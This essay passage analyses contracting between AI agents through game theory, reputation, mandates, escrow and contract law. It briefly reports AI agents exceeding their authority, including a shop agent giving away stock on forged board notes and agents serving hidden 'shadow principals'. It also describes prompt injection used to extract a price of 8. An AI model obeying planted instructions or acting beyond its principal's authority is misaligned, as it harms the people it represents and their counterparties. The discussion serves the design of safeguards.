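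- *Enforcement*: each side can detect a breach by the other and respond to it.

PYMNTS reported that an AI agent running a newsroom shop trusted forged board notes. Giving away the shop's stock on that basis failed the test of authority, because nobody entitled to approve it had done so.

In Raffles v Wichelhaus, an English case of 1864, the two sides understood their contract differently. It was for cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called Peerless, but two ships of that name made the voyage, one leaving in October and the other in December, and each side meant a different one. The court did not make the buyer pay. Two language models could make the same mistake with "delivery within 30 days" if one counts from the order and the other from the payment.

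The agreement fails the incentive test if the machine-part seller can save 15 by using a cheaper alloy and doesn't expect to deal with the buyer again. The buyer's promise to keep the seller's drawings secret can't be enforced if the seller has no way to find out whether a rival has seen them.

### When a repeated deal enforces itself

Suppose the buyer orders one machine part a month at a price of 80. As before, a sound part earns the seller 20. A part made of the cheaper alloy looks the same and earns the seller 35, but it breaks within the month, and the buyer never orders again. Let δ be the seller's discount factor per month.

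1. Keeping the deal is worth 20 + 20δ + 20δ² + …, which adds up to 20/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating is worth 35 once and nothing afterwards.
3. The seller keeps the deal if 20/(1 − δ) ≥ 35, which means that δ is at least 15/35, or about 0.43.

Even a fairly impatient seller honours the deal, because cheating gains it 15 now but loses it 20 in every later month. The buyer has a stronger incentive to cheat if it pays after delivery, because it can keep a part worth 100 without paying. It then honours the deal only if its discount factor is at least 0.8.

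The calculation assumes that the orders continue. If there is only a 40% chance each month of another order, the seller's effective discount factor is at most 0.40, so the seller cheats. A known final order is worse, because the seller will cheat on it. Good behaviour on the order before it then earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. A contract that renews until someone cancels it avoids this problem because neither side knows in advance which order will be the last.

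It also assumes that the buyer notices every bad part. If the buyer notices each one with probability *q*, and the seller can cheat until caught, the threshold becomes 15/(15 + 20*q*). This is 0.60 when the buyer notices half the bad parts and 0.88 when it notices a tenth.

### A reputation that its owner can edit

The buyer's refusal to order again deters the seller only if the buyer knows whom to refuse. This is difficult because a principal can change its agent's model or instructions within minutes, which is also the problem with relying on an agent's record of refusing threats.

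A seller caught shipping bad parts can blame the old model and announce a new one. If the buyer accepts the excuse half the time, the effect is the same as if the buyer noticed only half of the bad parts, and the threshold rises to 0.60. Model changes also hurt honest sellers, because 50 good deliveries under one model are little evidence of how the next will behave. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book market, the model mattered more than the instructions.

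An altered prompt is harder to notice because the model's name stays the same. The seller could run an honest agent for 50 small sales, then rewrite its instructions just before an order for ten parts, on which the cheap alloy saves 150 at once. Losing the later monthly orders would deter this only if the seller's discount factor were at least 150/170, or about 0.88.

Copying lets one seller trade under many names. If a new name costs less than 15 and buyers trust newcomers, the seller can cheat on every sale and change names after each one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that markets with cheap names tend to treat newcomers badly until they have earned some trust, so honest newcomers suffer because of dishonest ones. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, that a seller can build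 a false record by trading with itself.

The best remedy is to attach the record of breaches to the principal instead of the agent. A registered company can't easily abandon its name, and a breach by one of its agents would count against all of its agents.

### Gaps in the contract

Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it doesn't settle what happens in every event, either because nobody foresaw the event or because no court could verify it. A gap can prevent a deal if one side expects the other to exploit it. Suppose the seller spends 50 of its 60 on tooling that fits only this buyer's part, and the contract calls for a part "suitable for the buyer's machine". Once the seller has paid for the tooling, the buyer can modify its machine, declare the part unsuitable and offer to renegotiate.

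The seller now has only 10 left to spend on a part worth 100. If the two sides split the difference, the price is 55 and the seller loses 5 overall. A seller that foresees this won't buy the tooling, so the two sides lose the whole surplus of 40. This is the *hold-up problem*. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart analysed ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and argued that ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more. Here the buyer could pay for the tooling in advance.

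Renegotiation can also help both sides. If the part turns out to cost 110 to make, both can gain by cancelling the order for a fee. But renegotiation also undermines punishment. If the buyer punishes a seller that cheats by never ordering again, the buyer loses 20 a month too, so it will be tempted to forgive. A better punishment would compensate the buyer, for example by making the seller supply the next part at cost, for 60, which earns the buyer 40 and the seller nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 20 the seller gives up next month is worth 18 today, more than the 15 it gained by cheating, and the buyer has no wish to waive the punishment.

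Agents can reopen talks with little effort. This lets them fix a real gap in a contract within minutes, but a buyer's agent could also ask for a discount every day until the seller's agent gives in. A principal therefore needs to restrict its agent's power to amend a contract as tightly as its power to sign one.

### Limits, approvals and mandates

Ordinary code that limits an agent's purchases has to cap the total as well as the unit price, because an agent that can't pay more than 100 per part can still buy 50 unneeded parts at 99. The code also has to cover terms other than price, such as exclusivity. Mao and colleagues recommend permissions for one narrow task rather than standing authority over an account. They also recommend keeping the payment keys in a part of the system separate from the language model, so that a manipulated model can request a payment but can't sign one.

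Human approval catches errors that fixed limits don't cover, but people's time is expensive. Suppose a review costs 10, the agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of contracts, and a mistake costs a quarter of the contract's value. If the reviewer catches every mistake, a review saves 0.5% of the contract's value on average, so it is worthwhile for contracts above 2,000. If the reviewer misses half of the mistakes, the threshold doubles to 4,000. Walmart follows the same logic in letting software settle terms on its own only for some cheap items. A counterparty can evade a threshold by splitting a large order into smaller ones, so the principal should apply the threshold to the running total with each counterparty.

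The other side also needs to know what an agent is authorized to do. The principal can state this in a *mandate*, which has a digital signature that anyone can check. But a mandate to buy "at up to 100" reveals the buyer's reservation value. The buyer can instead publish a mandate without a price and sign the final terms separately, or use a trusted service that confirms only that the agreed price is within the limit.

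Verifying an agent's identity shows whom it represents but not how it will behave. Mao and colleagues note that a signature or account number alone doesn't show what the agent is allowed to agree to. They also warn that an agent can reach the right decision and still send the wrong payment, for instance by confusing units. Some payment protocols reduce this risk by recording the intended payment before carrying it out, so that a separate program can check the payment against the record.

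### Logs and escrow

A log helps prove a breach if neither side can alter it, for example because each holds a copy that both have signed. It can show what the agents agreed, but not why a model accepted the terms.

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, which removes the buyer's temptation to keep the goods without paying. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, two agents sign their terms, the buyer's payment goes into escrow, and an evaluator agent decides whether the delivery meets the terms. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on the platform behind this protocol had done over $3 million of business without escrow or verification.

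The evaluator can be corrupt. A seller that ships a worthless part saves 60, so it would pay a bribe of almost 60 for a favourable verdict. A deposit that the evaluator forfeits if caught can prevent this, but if bribery is detected only half the time, the deposit must exceed 120, which is more than a working part is worth. The seller may also secretly run the evaluator. Mao and colleagues suggest drawing a panel of evaluators at random and watching for unusual approval rates, though evaluators that run on the same model could share a weakness.

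No protocol compared in the survey covers all five of its concerns: agent integrity, payment authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. The survey lists four open problems. No benchmark combines irreversible payments, settlement between agents and slow manipulation. Monitoring checks transactions one at a time, but some harm builds up over weeks. Nobody has settled how to choose evaluators and stop them colluding. Researchers have paid little attention to conventional payment systems, where, unlike on a blockchain, a bank can sometimes reverse a mistake. The survey mostly covers blockchain systems, several of them still drafts, so it is a better guide to possible attacks than to how often they succeed.

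### Rules for the form of offers

The widely used Model Context Protocol links an agent to its tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which more than 150 organisations have adopted, lets agents find and message one another. Neither makes negotiation efficient or gives agents an incentive to be honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* adds bargaining rules to Agent2Agent messages. A program that checks the messages enforces these rules, for instance by returning an offer made after the deadline, and attaches a warning to suspicious messages.

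In the main test, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and they had opposite preferences. In the basic version, giving each agent all of its preferred good creates a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly creates 300, or 75% of that. The researchers ran 30 negotiations per condition on two small Llama models.

| Condition | Smaller model: agreements | Smaller model: share of possible value | Larger model: agreements | Larger model: share of possible value |
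|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 90% | 75% | 93% | 76% |
| Fixed format | 100% | 76% | 100% | 84% |
| Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78% | 100% | 83% |

The last column for each model counts only negotiations that ended in agreement. Two of the smaller model's three failures in free text were agreements that the scoring program had missed, so its true agreement rate was about 97%. The format therefore made little difference to whether that model agreed, and its deals remained close to an even split. The checks made the smaller model's results much more consistent. The paper reports the same effect for the larger model, but that change is small enough to be chance.

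The rules need to be written carefully. The program warns about any offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, and requires a stated reason for a second such offer in a row, even though such an offer is an ordinary concession.

The researchers also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is always to bid one's true value. The bidder who valued the item most won every time. The larger model bid exactly 90, its true value, in all 30 auctions. The smaller model did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors didn't affect the outcome because the next bidder valued the item at only 65. If a rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90. A firm that switches models could therefore change how its agents bid without seeing any difference in the results.

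A test with three agents sharing five tasks succeeded once in 24 attempts. The software gave the agents the same instructions in every condition, so the result doesn't show whether the format caused the failures.

### Who is bound when an agent errs

A human agent who exceeds their authority may fail to bind the principal, unless the principal made them appear authorised. The law mostly treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The Act also lets a person undo a mistake they made when dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. This rule does not protect a principal from mistakes made by its own software.

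In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can enact or adapt. Its guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, a system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. So a private instruction never to sell below 70 would not, by itself, release a seller from a sale its agent made at 62.

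Article 8, which is optional, makes an exception: the other side can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the seller's agent offers the part for 8 instead of 80, the buyer should realise that something is wrong. An offer of 62 would not give the buyer reason to suspect a mistake, but the exception would apply if a published mandate set a minimum of 70, because the buyer would then know that the agent had gone below it.

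Courts have reached similar results through the older law of mistake. In 2005 Singapore's Court of Appeal released a shop from contracts to sell printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, a price it had listed by accident, because the buyers knew that the price was a mistake. In a harder case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. The same court held by a majority that Quoine had no right to reverse them. The judges asked what the programmer of the winning software had known, and found that the programmer had not set the price to exploit someone's mistake. One judge dissented, arguing that any honest trader who saw the price would have recognised the error.

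The majority's approach suits software that follows fixed rules someone wrote. Nobody chooses a language model's offers in advance, so its developer's knowledge is a poor guide to whether the model took advantage of a mistake. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on a user's state of mind but left the matter to judges. If a log showed that the model had identified a price as a typing error and accepted it at once, its principal would find that evidence hard to explain.

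In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim concerned a careless statement, not a contract, and such small-claims decisions don't bind other courts.

A principal whose agent was manipulated should have a stronger case. A buyer that plants an instruction in its message to get a price of 8 can hardly claim that it thought the seller expected this. But the exception also requires that the seller could not reasonably have expected it, and as prompt injection becomes better known, a court might decide that the seller could have. The model law leaves rules on fraud and mistake in place, and these may serve the seller better. In American law, for example, a party can often escape a contract made by mistake if the other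 side caused the mistake. An invented rival bid raises the ordinary question of misrepresentation, regardless of whether a person or a program believed it.

### Writing the answer into the contract

Firms can set rules for automated contracting in their own contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses, written for a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute but not yet adopted. Under these clauses, the parties list or describe the systems each may use, promise to set them up in line with the contract, and accept responsibility for what their own systems do. They can define an "unexpected outcome" by limits in the contract, by what the parties could reasonably expect, or by the user's own settings.

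The draft offers four rules for such an outcome:

- The user isn't bound.
- The user can object, and the parties review the action together.
- The user can reject or accept the outcome by giving prompt notice.
- The user can reject it by giving prompt notice, and is otherwise bound.

A party that can reject a deal its agent made can profit by waiting to see how the market moves. Suppose a seller's agent sells 1,000 parts for later delivery at 68, below the seller's private minimum of 70. The seller can call the sale unexpected and cancel it if the price of alloy rises the next day, or keep the deal if the price falls. Limits written into the contract are safer because the buyer can check them. A one-hour deadline for rejecting the deal would also leave the seller less time to watch the market than a requirement of "prompt" notice does.

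The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Anthropic has asked law firms how an agent should represent a client. Anthropic declined to comment. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), the company wants to learn how lawyers protect a client's interests while also caring about a fair result. It is working on norms for talks between models, including how often an agent should consult its user and how to make it sceptical of a counterparty without making it paranoid. It has also explored asking users to sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Colliander (2026) writes in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that the problem has no clear precedent.

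Lawyers' rules answer some of these questions. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle, and a lawyer may not lie about a material fact, though the price a client would accept usually doesn't count as one. This matches the earlier distinction between bluffing about a limit and inventing a rival bid. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a lawyer who breaks the rules can lose their licence, while the consequences of an agent's misconduct fall on its principal or developer.

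The American rules on forming contracts through automated agents are over 25 years old. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap in that area when it published Project Deal and argued that the legal and policy frameworks for agents that transact for people don't yet exist, a claim *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* repeated in its headline. The larger gap is over who pays when an agent's developer, rather than its user, caused the loss. UNCITRAL's model law leaves that question to other law.

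### Firms have courts and states mostly don't

A court can make even a one-off deal hold. If cheating saves the seller 15, and the buyer would win a claim half the time, damages of 30 remove the expected gain. Firms can also agree on arbitration, and under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries will enforce the award against the loser's property. But few firms would sue abroad over a part worth 100, so for small cross-border deals they depend on escrow and reputation almost as much as if there were no courts.

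States have good rules about authority. A treaty negotiator carries a document called full powers, which works like a signed mandate, and ratification gives the government a further chance to approve. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can contest its consent on grounds such as error or fraud. Enforcement is the weak point, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot compel a powerful state to comply. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

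Agreements between states therefore have to enforce themselves, and the gain from cheating can be large. If keeping a deal yields 20 a year and breaking it would yield 2,000 once, a state will keep it only if its discount factor is at least 0.99. A government that expects to lose office soon is unlikely to value the future so highly. States can lower the threshold by allowing inspections and by dividing the deal into small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating on any one of them. An AI negotiator could draft a schedule of these steps, but earlier signing or better wording wouldn't make either state more likely to keep to it.

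### Mediating the choice of agents

The safeguards described so far assume the principals have already chosen their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that a mediator should influence that choice. In their example, two principals each choose an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Each does best by choosing the cheap model, and the second by also adding the tool, which gives both a payoff of 3.90. If both chose the expensive model and the second left out the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

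If a platform bans the tool, both principals still choose cheap models, but their gains become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second principal loses 0.05 and would need compensation to agree to the ban. A mediator can also pay principals to choose certain agents, recommend a matching pair, or control what information principals receive.

Madmon and Tennenholtz then used data from bargaining games among 13 language models. Allowing only Google's Gemini models raised the principals' total gain by about 11%. The restriction also had to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash, because otherwise both principals might settle on it and do worse than with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for principals who followed the advice, raised the total by about 30%, though the vouchers cost about 10% of the original total. These models are now old, and the calculation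 assumes that principals know how every pairing performs.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes designing the whole market. It discusses auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget of a special currency, which would stop richer principals from using their wealth to outbid others. It also suggests controlling how easily trouble in a market of agents can spread to the wider economy. But equal budgets don't make the agents equally capable, and someone has to issue the currency and police the boundary between the agent market and the wider economy.

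The main objection to all these schemes is that the mediator has interests of its own. A platform that allows only one developer's models may be owned by that developer, and it could cancel out an 11% gain by raising its fees by the same amount. Most of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples assume a mediator that wants the principals to do well, but their account of information control also covers one with other aims. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve without its user's knowledge. A mediator that recommends agents gives these parties another way to influence the negotiation.

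Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that mediators should be transparent and should intervene only where there is evidence of a problem. To be transparent, a mediator would have to disclose the data behind each recommendation so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. Paying the mediator a fixed fee, whichever agents the principals choose, would remove one motive for bias. Principals also need to be free to refuse the advice. This favours vouchers over bans, because a principal that suspects the mediator can give up the voucher and send its own agent.
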